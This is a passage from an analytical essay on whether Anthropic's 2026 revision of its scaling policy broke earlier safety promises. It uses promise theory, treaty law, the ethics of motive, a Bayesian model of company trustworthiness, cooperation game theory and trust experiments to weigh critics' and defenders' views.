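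The timing of the warning counts more clearly against Anthropic. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the following month. The public learned of it about a year later. In the meantime, Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, which both kept the old structure. Mowshowitz says the board approved the change very shortly before the announcement, so the company had no settled decision to report in early 2025. It could still have told readers that it was reconsidering its central commitment.

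Scanlon's account has trouble with people who never believed the promise. Yudkowsky said he had never trusted Anthropic's policy at all, so on a strict reading the company gave him no assurance to betray later. Habryka's doubts in 2023 raise the same difficulty. David Owens avoids it with a rival theory in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012). For Owens, a promise gives the person who receives it authority over what the promisor may do, whatever that person expects. A chronic debtor who promises to repay a loan owes the money even to a friend who never expects to see it again. On this theory, sceptics can therefore complain about a broken promise, provided the company made it to them.

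On either theory, Anthropic promised something, though less than never to change its policy. Most plausibly, it promised to pause under stated conditions and not to abandon that basic arrangement except in something like the emergency it had described. If so, Anthropic broke a promise to the people who had received that assurance when it adopted version 3.0, even though it followed its own amendment procedure.

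### Promises with an escape clause

An escape clause lets a company depart from a commitment without breaking it, so an assessor should check whether the clause already listed the company's reason for departing.

METR, then called ARC Evals, recommended an escape clause from the start. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) discusses the danger that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Under the suggested wording, a developer could sometimes continue scaling if it believed that rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including campaigning intensively for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also keep working with governments on immediate limits for every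 developer, including itself.

The clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was looser than METR's. It let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a careless rival posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR's wording required the developer to try everything else first, but Anthropic could start trying to persuade the government after lowering its safeguards.

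OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a more exact clause. If a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area of capability, but only if it meets four conditions. OpenAI's shorter announcement mentioned only a release, so an assessor should work from the framework itself.

| OpenAI's condition | What an assessor can check |
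|---|---|
| It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this | The rival's published tests and safeguards, though a system that the rival uses only internally is much harder to investigate |
| It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | Any reasoning that OpenAI publishes, since the condition rests on its own assessment |
| It publicly acknowledges the adjustment | Whether there is a statement, and when it appeared |
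| It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's | The information that OpenAI promises to share in support of this claim |

A company with no such clause can cite competition whenever it likes, and outsiders can only believe it or doubt it. If the company has a clause like OpenAI's, outsiders can ask which rival it means, what that rival released and whether the rival's safeguards were worse. The company's motive then matters much less. Even if OpenAI's executives were glad that a careless rival had given them an excuse, they would have kept their word as long as they met all four conditions. The clause still requires some trust, because OpenAI would judge the overall risk itself.

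Anthropic did not invoke its own clause when it adopted version 3.0. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did cite competition, saying in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This resembles the reason in the clause, but the clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in response to a rival that had reached a particular threshold without adequate safeguards. It did not allow Anthropic to abandon, in advance, its general commitment to pause. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross a threshold.

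Karnofsky's explanation fits the competitor clause even less well. He said the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws. He did not think the risk from current models was high, and he said the poor prospects for strong global policy were not new. None of this would have met the clause's conditions, though correcting flaws fits Anthropic's general right to update the policy as it learned more.

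Anthropic could have drafted version 3.0 and held it in reserve until it needed to invoke the clause. Karnofsky leaned against this, but said it would not obviously have been wrong. He had also come to doubt METR's wording, which assumed that a company would know when its scaling had become dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position can't honestly announce that its scaling is no longer safe, so METR's clause is of little use to it. A company could fix this flaw by rewording the clause, for example so that it applies when the company can no longer rule the danger out.

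### When circumstances change

Sometimes circumstances change in a way that no escape clause covers. For treaties, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) addresses this situation. A state may withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach.

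The International Court of Justice applies this rule strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited the political upheaval since the signing, the project's reduced economic value and new knowledge about the environment. The court held that these changes did not radically transform the obligations. It added that the treaty already contained articles that let the two states take account of new environmental knowledge.

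The tests used for treaties also help to separate a surprise from a difficulty the company foresaw from the start, although a safety framework isn't a treaty. Competition was a known difficulty. METR wrote about careless rivals in 2023, and Anthropic warned against using them as an excuse in its first policy and included a clause about them in version 2.2.

The political change is a better candidate for an excuse. Karnofsky recalls that companies introduced these policies when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak, and he had hoped for far more progress by 2026. However, Anthropic never made regulation a condition of its commitment to pause, and the word "unilaterally" suggests the opposite. Some critics also think Anthropic helped create the political climate it now cites. Mowshowitz quotes one of them, I.M.J. McInnis, who argued that political will depends partly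 on what leading developers tell the public, and that Amodei had repeatedly disparaged the idea of a pause. If McInnis is right, the excuse is weaker, although Anthropic never promised to speak in favour of a pause.

The difficulty of measuring danger was more plausibly a surprise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its evaluations would be hard to design, but it does not seem to have expected to spend most of a year unable to say whether a risk was high or low. This is a good reason to change the tests and thresholds, but a weaker reason to give up the commitment to pause when the danger is clear.

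### Can a bad motive make a permissible change wrong?

An assessor may decide that a company was entitled to change its commitment, then learn that it did so for a bad reason. In the original story about Tarn, the executives did not know that the outside laboratory was insecure, so one could criticise them for ignoring the evidence they had. To isolate their motive, suppose instead that they knew about the poor security but did not care, and dropped the test only to save the contract. A conscientious company with the same information would also have dropped the test.

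The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would say that Tarn acted permissibly. In "Self-Defense" (1991), she imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. She argues that it would be very odd to answer that it depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he won't learn about them by examining his own mind. For Thomson, a person's intentions affect what we should think of that person, but not what the person may do.

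The same test works for motives. If Tarn's executives had asked a safety expert whether they should send the model to the laboratory, the expert would have asked about the laboratory's computers, not about the contract.

Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he distinguishes between asking what a person may do and criticising how that person decided. But he thinks motives matter in other ways, because they help us predict what someone will do next and change what an act means to the people it affects. For example, a man who visits his aunt in hospital because he hopes to inherit her house may be good company. If she finds out, she has no reason to wish he had stayed at home, but she has reason to think differently about their relationship. Similarly, people who live with the risks of Tarn's models should be glad that Tarn did not send the model to an insecure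 laboratory, but they have learned that their safety played no part in the decision.

Steven Sverdlik argues in *Motive and Rightness* (2011) that motive sometimes affects whether an act is right. Discrimination is a persuasive example. A landlord may turn down an applicant for many reasons, but one who does so out of racial hatred seems to act wrongly, not merely to reveal a bad character. Thomson's defenders can reply that applicants are entitled to a decision that ignores race. On that view, the landlord's motive matters because acting on it violates this entitlement, and motives need not affect the rightness of acts in general.

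Even on this reply, motive can matter, because a company can promise to decide on certain grounds. In 2023 Anthropic said it would update its policy as it learned more about models and safety. If it had later changed the policy purely to win customers, it would have gone beyond the purpose for which it reserved the right to amend, even if a company with better motives could have adopted the same text. Karnofsky's explanation, that Anthropic had learned from flaws in the design, falls within that purpose. He was also open about weighing risk reduction against costs to the business, because he thought this approach would reduce risk more in the end. To judge whether Anthropic stayed within its right to amend, an assessor therefore has to ask why it made the change.

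### Insincere promises and abandoned ones

Making a promise insincerely is different from dropping it for a bad motive. If Tarn's executives never meant to use the outside laboratory, they wronged the people they deceived, even if they later kept the promise for fear of exposure. If they meant to keep the promise but dropped it two years later to save a contract, they may have acted badly in dropping it, but they made it honestly.

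Thomson's argument doesn't excuse someone who makes an insincere promise. Her pilot can ignore his own intentions because they don't change the facts about the factory or the hospital. But someone who makes a promise is telling others what he intends to do, so his honesty depends partly on his intentions.

These charges also call for different evidence. An assessor can judge whether a company was sincere by looking at what it did while the promise was in force. Anthropic, for example, promised to prepare its finances for a pause and later promised to run exercises for one. Records of serious preparation would suggest that it meant what it said. The timing of the decision and what the executives knew are more useful for judging why a company dropped a promise.

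Some evidence suggests that Anthropic took its commitments seriously. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on strong protection against people who try to trick the company's models into helping with weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this otherwise. Thomas, however, recalls being fairly open about thinking that unilateral pauses were unlikely. This doesn't prove that the commitments were insincere, because Thomas could have expected Anthropic to finish its safeguards in time, and one employee's forecast doesn't establish what the company intended.

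A company can also make a promise sincerely and stop meaning it well before it tells anyone. When version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky argued that it sent regulators an accurate message, because companies were not planning to take the strictest measures on their own whether or not the policy changed. If that was already true of Anthropic in 2025, people who read version 2.2 were relying on an intention the company no longer had. Anthropic would then have been like a swimming pool that leaves up a "lifeguard on duty" sign after the lifeguard has quit, which would not mean that anyone had lied in 2023. The public evidence does not establish when Anthropic's intentions changed, or that it acted in bad faith at any point.

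### Right to drop the policy, and still accountable

Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy but must still answer for breaking its promise. In the exchange Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka adds that the company should never have published the policy, given what it was trying to do. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks it would be a mistake to stop merely because of the old policy. Others would then think the company had restricted itself by accident and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

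Even if Anthropic was right to change its policy, it may have been at fault for making the original promise. Someone who promises the same spare room to two friends has to disappoint one of them. They may choose sensibly between the friends and still deserve blame for promising the room twice. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable, and if that was obvious in 2023, Anthropic should not have used it to win people's trust. The charge is weaker if, as Karnofsky maintains, the company could only have discovered the flaws through experience.

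Someone who acts justifiably can also owe something to the people the act harms. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the crew kept a ship tied to a dock during a violent storm because casting off would have been reckless. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that they had acted prudently, but it still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock, because they had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Similarly, Anthropic could be right to change its policy and still owe something to those who relied on the old one. That might include a frank admission that it had given them a misleading impression. Thomas has made such an admission, but only for himself.

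Karnofsky would prefer critics to examine whether a revision is good on its merits, without strongly presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He has a point, because too much hostility to revisions could leave companies stuck with bad rules. But asking a company to make amends need not have that effect. The shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock and still had good reason to keep the ship there, since the ship was worth far more than the repairs.

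Habryka's position is therefore consistent, because he doesn't insist that Anthropic pause under the old policy as part of holding it accountable. How much Anthropic owes depends on how far people relied on its promise and what they lost, not on why it broke the promise. The shipowner would have owed the same sum if the captain had cared only about the cargo, although a dock owner might reasonably consider the captain's motives before letting him moor there again.

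## Estimating how far the change lowers trust in the commitments that remain

A dock owner deciding whether to let the same captain moor again has to predict how the captain will behave. Anyone deciding how far to rely on what remains of a company's safety framework after a weakening revision has to make a similar prediction about the company. People who want bad faith to count against every remaining commitment are claiming that it helps predict how the company will treat those commitments, and a small calculation helps to test that claim. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured them for a real company, but they help show which assumptions matter.

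### Two kinds of company

Suppose AI companies come in two kinds, steady companies that drop only commitments that prove mistaken and opportunists that drop any commitment that becomes burdensome. Outsiders can't tell them apart by reading their frameworks, since an opportunist can copy a steady company's wording.

An assessor begins by giving a company a 60% chance of being steady. Over the next few years, a steady company has a 20% chance of weakening a commitment, and an opportunist has a 70% chance. Among 100 companies like this one, 60 would be steady, and 12 of those would weaken something. The other 40 would be opportunists, and 28 of them would. So 40 companies in all would weaken a commitment, and only 12 of those would be steady. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

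P(steady | weakening) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30

The company has also promised to halt training if a model begins to evade human control, which could be extremely expensive. Suppose a steady company would keep this promise 80% of the time, since even well-meaning people misjudge things or give way under pressure, and an opportunist would keep it 20% of the time. The credibility of the promise is the average of these two rates, weighted by how likely the company is to be of each kind:

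Before the revision: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

After the revision: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The promise to halt training has become less credible even though the company did not change it. That drop is justified only if the people who made the revision, or people with similar habits and incentives, would also decide whether to halt training. If the executives behind the revision had since left, the assessor should move the estimate part of the way back towards 0.56.

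How far trust falls also depends on whether the old commitment was a good one. Both kinds of company would probably drop a commitment that was burdensome and mistaken, so dropping it is little evidence of which kind a company is. Dropping one that was burdensome but sound is much stronger evidence of opportunism. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy would soon have required protection against state-backed hackers, which the company could achieve only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. He thought this would be a bad idea. Someone who agrees with him should lose little trust in Anthropic merely because it dropped the rule, while someone who thinks a pause would have been right should lose a lot.

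### Adding evidence about motive

Suppose the assessor finds evidence that the company made the change for commercial reasons, such as a leaked message about a contract. Among companies that weaken a commitment, such evidence might turn up for 10% of the steady ones, since their staff also talk about money, and for 50% of the opportunists. With these rates, the probability that the company is steady falls from 0.30 to about 0.08, and the credibility of the promise to halt training falls to about 0.25.

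Alternatively, the assessor might find evidence that the company had really learned something, such as dated test results showing that the old rule didn't work. If the assessor would find such evidence for 60% of steady companies and 15% of opportunists, the probability that the company is steady rises to 0.63. The promise's credibility is then about 0.58, slightly higher than before the revision.

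The same steps work for a commitment that is easy to keep, such as publishing a safety report on schedule. Suppose a steady company would keep it 95% of the time and an opportunist would keep it 90% of the time.

| What the assessor knows | Probability that the company is steady | Credibility of the costly commitment | Credibility of the cheap commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision yet | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
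| The company weakened a commitment | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| It did so, with evidence of a commercial motive | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| It did so, with evidence of real learning | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

For the costly commitment, the gap between the two motives (0.25 against 0.58) is larger than the fall caused by the revision (from 0.56 to 0.38). With these numbers, an assessor who considered the revision but ignored the motive would leave out the more informative evidence. This result depends on how good the evidence of motive is. If steady companies and opportunists were equally likely to produce that evidence, it would not change the estimate.

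A company's stated reason is often useless as evidence of its motive. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said it had "learned a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, but an opportunist would say the same. Karnofsky's longer account is better evidence because it names particular failures, such as the trial that could not settle how dangerous the models were, and other people can check some of those details. Still, he works for the company and led the revision, so an assessor should look for other evidence too.

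Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" is hard to use for a different reason, which is that either a steady company or an opportunist could say the same thing. The steady company might conclude that a pause is pointless when rivals carry on, while the opportunist might just want to keep up with them.

An assessor can also easily count the same evidence twice. Ten articles about one leaked message are one piece of evidence. Similarly, an assessor may suspect a commercial motive partly because the change was made late at night, just before a product launch, in which case counting both the motive and the timing would count the timing twice.

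### Which commitments lose the most

A simple formula explains why the cheap commitment barely moved:

Fall in credibility = fall in P(steady) × (steady company's rate − opportunist's rate)

After the revision, the probability that the company is steady is 0.30 lower. For the promise to halt training, the two rates differ by 0.60, so credibility falls by 0.18. For the report, they differ by 0.05, so credibility falls by 0.015, a twelfth as much.

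An assessor who finds bad faith should therefore discount each remaining commitment roughly in proportion to what the company would have to sacrifice to keep it. Companies acting in good and bad faith will both keep easy promises, but their conduct diverges as the sacrifice grows. The rule fails at the extreme. If keeping a promise would bankrupt the company, perhaps neither kind would keep it, so there is little trust to lose. Similarly, Williams and Freund were less worried than others by the loss of Anthropic's old pledge, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause.

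The cost of keeping a promise can also change with the circumstances. Tarn's promise to publish its test results every year costs little to keep in a good year, but when the results would frighten customers, publishing them in full might cost as much as cancelling a product. A company that lied about its reasons for one change has given people reason to doubt the contents of its next report, even if they can be fairly sure it will appear.

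For the commitments in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and others that Williams and Freund describe, an assessor might reason as follows:

| Anthropic's commitment | Cost of keeping it | How much evidence of bad faith should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regular Risk Reports | Low, unless the news is bad | Little for whether they appear, more for whether they are frank |
| Have a third party check each year that it followed its main procedures | Low | Little |
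| Keep its existing protections against weapons misuse | Moderate, since the filters also block some legitimate requests | Somewhat |
| Try to match a rival's better safety measure | Moderate, since it covers only measures of comparable cost | Somewhat, because Anthropic estimates the cost |
| Delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead | Very high | A great deal |

### What outside enforcement changes

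If somebody else can detect a broken promise and punish it, an opportunist has a selfish reason to keep it. Suppose a regulator can inspect the company's training runs and impose a fine larger than the savings from carrying on. A steady company might then halt training 90% of the time and an opportunist 70%. The credibility of the promise would start at 0.82, fall to 0.76 after the revision and reach only 0.72 after evidence of a commercial motive. Without the regulator, it fell to 0.25. (How strongly companies really respond to penalties is a separate question.)

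Enforcement of this sort makes motive less important, but only if the company can't escape by rewriting the rule. For a company that writes its own framework, credibility has two parts:

Credibility = P(the commitment still stands when it matters) × P(the company keeps it, if it still stands)

Drake Thomas defends Anthropic mainly on the second part, whether it follows commitments that are still in force. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that the company has abided by its published policies and will continue to, and that people should criticise it loudly if it doesn't. Even if he is right and the chance that Anthropic follows a commitment still in force is 95%, the commitment's credibility is below 50% if there is only an even chance that it will survive until it is needed. California's fines for violating a framework make a company more likely to follow its commitments, but do little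 to make those commitments last, because the company may amend the framework. A requirement written into law would do both.

Outside rules already support some of Anthropic's remaining commitments. Williams and Freund note that the information in its Risk Reports broadly resembles what companies must report under California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice. So even someone who thinks very badly of Anthropic has reason to expect some kind of report. No comparable rule seems to back its promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

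### Why motive predicts conduct

All of this assumes that people who consider the burden on themselves once will do so again. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses game theory to explain why people make that assumption. It starts by observing that a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses people more than one who first asks how many pages it has.

In each round of their game, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the size of her temptation to defect, meaning how much she would gain by letting player 2 down. The temptation is low with probability *p*, which is more than half, and otherwise high. She chooses whether to look inside, and then she cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If he continues, another round follows with probability *w*.

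| Player 1's choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *a* | *b* |
| Defect when the temptation is low | *c*ₗ | *d* |
| Defect when the temptation is high | *c*ₕ | *d* |

The high temptation is worth more to player 1 than the low one, and both are worth more than *a*, which is positive. Player 2 gains from cooperation (*b* is positive) and loses from defection (*d* is negative). The loss is large enough that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is below zero, so player 2 would rather have no relationship than one with somebody who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

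Suppose player 1 always cooperates without looking, and player 2 leaves if she ever looks. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies an equilibrium, as long as:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × *c*ₗ + (1 − *p*) × *c*ₕ

The left side is what player 1 can expect from a lasting relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. Only the average matters because player 2 will leave as soon as player 1 looks, so if player 1 looks, she might as well defect whatever the envelope holds.

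If player 2 doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she defects, the condition is harder to meet:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ

Now the relationship has to be worth more than the largest temptation, because player 1 can wait for it and take it. For example, let *a* be 1 and *w* be 0.9, so that a lasting relationship is worth 10. If the temptation is 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 50 in the other, the average is 6.8. A player who never looks can sustain cooperation, since 10 is more than 6.8. A player who looks will cooperate until the temptation of 50 arrives, and then defect.

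Hoffman and colleagues also ran simulations in which successful strategies spread through a population. Cooperation without looking emerged in these simulations too, so people could come to care about motives without working out why.

For a company, looking in the envelope means checking what a safety commitment would cost the business before deciding whether to keep it. The cost is usually small, so a company that checks will usually have the same record as one that doesn't. Their conduct differs only when a great deal of money is at stake, which may be when the public most needs the commitment. Evidence that Tarn's executives dropped a test to save a contract is valuable because it shows outsiders that the executives weigh the cost before keeping a commitment.

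Hoffman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a politician who supports gay marriage only once it is popular. Women's rights campaigners have reason to distrust him too, even if he has always supported their cause, because he would probably drop it if that ever suited him. An assessor makes the same inference when they lower their trust in Tarn's promise to halt training because of how Tarn changed its testing rule.

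The game's lesson doesn't apply to every kind of calculation. Hoffman and colleagues say that people want a politician to think hard about the deaths a war would cause, but not about what the war would do for his re-election. Similarly, a company that abandons a safety rule because the rule makes accidents more likely has considered the harm to others, while one that abandons it because of lost sales has considered its own losses. This is the difference between the two kinds of evidence in the earlier calculation. Karnofsky's position doesn't fit neatly into either, because he counts the cost to the business, but for the sake of reducing risk. He may be right to, but someone who reasons this way is still looking in the envelope, because they check what a commitment would cost the business before deciding whether to keep it.

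In the game, motive stops mattering if even the largest temptation is worth less than the relationship, because a selfish player would then cooperate anyway. Strong enforcement has a similar effect. Motive also stops mattering if defection does little harm, as with a missed deadline for a blog post. Neither condition seems to hold for a promise to delay a very dangerous model.

The game fits companies imperfectly. It assumes that player 2 can see whether player 1 looked, while outsiders rarely see a board's deliberations. A large company also can't avoid knowing its own costs, although it could give the decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on those costs. Finally, the game lets player 2 walk away, as an AI company's employees, customers and investors can, but people who live with the risks of its models can't.

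Another worry is that an AI company may face its largest temptation only once, with no later round in which anybody could punish it. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) addresses this with a model that has no repeated rounds. In the model, people who don't look at the payoffs show that a large temptation won't sway them, which makes others more willing to deal with them in the first place. The argument therefore doesn't depend on repetition, though player 2 still needs a choice of partners.

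### Where to start

The calculation began with a 60% chance that the company was steady, and an assessor needs some basis for that figure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best available record of how AI companies treat voluntary promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed up to eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers used the commitments' own wording to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

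The average company scored 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after most of the others, scored 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also advertising. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

The contrast between reporting capabilities and protecting weights would fit with companies mostly keeping the promises that cost them little, but Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed. A company may protect its weights well and, for good security reasons, say little about how. Some companies mostly didn't develop their own models, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applied to them. Programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws also fit the pattern less well, because their scores averaged 34% even though they are probably cheap compared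 with serious security.

The choice of comparison group matters a lot. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 39%. If an assessor took 52% as the starting credibility of a costly promise, that would imply a probability of about 0.54 that the company was steady. A figure of 74% would imply about 0.91, and the 17% for weight security is lower than the rate assumed for a pure opportunist. None of these is a proper estimate, because companies could meet most of the 30 indicators without giving up anything very valuable. But they suggest that 0.6 is not unreasonably harsh, and that two careful people could start with very different estimates.

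### How far the critics and defenders discount

The next table shows how the credibility of the promise to halt training changes for people who accept the same evidence but start with different opinions of the company.

| Starting probability that the company is steady | Before the revision | After the revision | With evidence of a commercial motive | With evidence of real learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
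| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

After the revision, the person who started at 0.9 still trusts the promise more than the person in the middle did before it. The person who started at 0.1 hardly changes their estimate, whatever the evidence. They could all agree on exactly what a leaked message shows and still disagree almost as much about whether the company would halt.

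Yudkowsky's position resembles the bottom row. He never believed in Anthropic's policy, so he has little trust left to lose. He started with so little because, as Mowshowitz quotes him, he can recall only one case in which somebody at an AI company kept a promise to do something safe and expensive later. That person was Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, who turned down higher offers and sold the company to Google in return for an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its side of the deal.

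Yudkowsky's tally is consistent with the 52% average because he counts only expensive promises that have come due. But he is working from memory, and broken promises are easier to remember than those a company quietly keeps. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards its policy called for, at some cost to the business. That counts against his tally only if the promise was expensive enough to be included.

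Tegmark also heavily discounts the commitments that remain. In his mocking summary, Anthropic told people in 2024 that they could trust its safety promises, then said "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026. That joke alone supports only the fall from the second column of the table to the third. If true, his accusation that Anthropic's executives are two-faced would justify a larger discount, because it concerns bad faith.

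Other critics point to an earlier reversal. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that after it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason to trust it. If both reversals count as independent evidence, the probability that Anthropic is steady falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and then to 0.11, and the credibility of a costly promise drops to 0.27. That is nearly as low as it would be after one reversal with proof of a commercial motive. But Habryka concedes that the evidence for the earlier promise is mostly private. The same competitive pressure may also explain both reversals, in which case the second adds less evidence than the first.

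Mowshowitz has little trust in the remaining commitments, but he doesn't accuse anyone of opportunism. He says the revision doesn't mean that Karnofsky or Anthropic don't care about safety, only that they will do whatever they think is right at the time. He therefore agrees with Habryka that the company should say "intending" instead of "committed". He rejected Thomas's proposed compromise, "committed to under this policy".

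In the calculation, Mowshowitz's argument lowers the rate at which a steady company keeps its costly promises. If the company treats each promise as a plan it may reconsider, that rate might fall from 80% to 50%. Even if the chance that the company is steady stays at 0.6, the credibility of the promise to halt training becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.38. Earlier, the revision produced the same figure by raising suspicion of opportunism. Evidence of good motives would restore trust in that case, but it can't do much here, because Mowshowitz already grants that the company may mean well. Restoring trust here would take something that makes the promise harder to abandon.

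Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the new commitments "still have some heft". His main example was more verifiable transparency involving third parties. He said Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be and was trying to work out which firm commitments would do the most good. Habryka answered that a company can't make firm commitments as an experiment, because a commitment it is only trying out isn't firm.

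Habryka is right about the word, but Bowman chose a good example. Reports and outside checks require little sacrifice and are easy to observe, so they should keep most of their credibility even with people who think poorly of Anthropic. Bowman's argument supports the promise to delay a highly capable model much less. Someone could accept everything he says about transparency and still think the chance that Anthropic would go through with a costly delay is below one in three.

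### Does an early announcement earn some trust back?

Anthropic announced its retreat before it had a model that would have forced it to pause. Mowshowitz thanks the company for this. He thinks openly breaking a commitment in advance shows more integrity than breaking it silently later or changing the policy just before a release. Williams and Freund similarly prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company would not follow.

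Suppose 80% of steady companies that weaken a commitment announce it early and explain it openly, but only 40% of opportunists do. If a company does both, the probability that it is steady rises from 0.30 to 0.46. The credibility of its promise to halt training rises from 0.38 to 0.48, which restores a little over half of what it lost when the company weakened the commitment.

That may be too generous. An opportunist also has reasons to retreat early, since the public will be less alarmed if no dangerous model is about to be released. And a company with a published framework can't easily hide a change to it, particularly under California's disclosure rules. If 60% of opportunists would have made the same announcement, the figure recovers only to 0.42.

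A company can also be honest without being steady. If it truthfully says that it will not make expensive sacrifices, people should expect none. Anthropic's openness is therefore better evidence that its Risk Reports will be frank than that it will ever stop training. A company can also lie about a sensible change, as in the version of Tarn's story where the executives hid the laboratory's weak security from thieves. Outsiders who learned the truth might trust Tarn to act safely and still want to check what it tells them.

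### Earning trust by keeping promises

Williams and Freund think Anthropic could rebuild trust by following through on its new policy, but how quickly depends on which promises it keeps. A steady company is four times as likely as an opportunist to keep a promise that is hard to keep, so keeping one would quadruple the odds that Anthropic is steady. After a revision with no evidence of motive, this would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.63, slightly above where it was before the revision. Keeping an easy promise raises the odds by less than 6%, so Anthropic would have to keep about 26 of them to earn as much trust.

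This is a reason not to be very impressed by Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research, since a company of either kind could probably manage two weeks. A longer wait might also do more for safety, and Olle Häggström, a critic of the company, calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period in a way that is "importantly costly". The delay the company announced in November probably does not qualify, because six weeks is not very long and its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

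## Checking the estimate against trust experiments and later conduct

The rates for steady companies and opportunists were invented, so the calculation can't show whether considering motive improves an assessor's predictions. People may resent bad motives without learning much from them about what somebody will do next. Psychologists and economists have measured how people react to lies, broken promises and selfish reasons, and a few have checked whether those reactions are accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some expensive decisions in 2026 that allow a rough test on real companies.

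### The same losses with and without a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 participants, almost all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. Each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to send back. In fact the researchers controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even when they had kept their money.

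Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a note in which the partner promised to return $12. These participants saw the same actions as everyone else, but their partner had also lied to them. Among participants who received no later message, those whose partner had lied were about 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in round six, after the partner had behaved well three times in a row. The researchers estimated that the gap would have stayed at about 37 points however long the game went on.

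Before round three, some participants received a new promise from their partner to return $9 every time. This raised the chance of passing in that round by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 if the partner had. An apology alone made no significant difference in either case, though it was short and offered no explanation or compensation.

These results suggest that a company that lied about one commitment will get little credit for announcing another, but they don't show that it deserves so little. Every partner in the game followed the same script, so the experiment couldn't measure whether liars are less trustworthy. Participants who stayed suspicious were therefore wrong about how their partner would behave, and it cost them money. From round three to round six they averaged $7.04 a round, against $7.60 for those whose partner had not lied.

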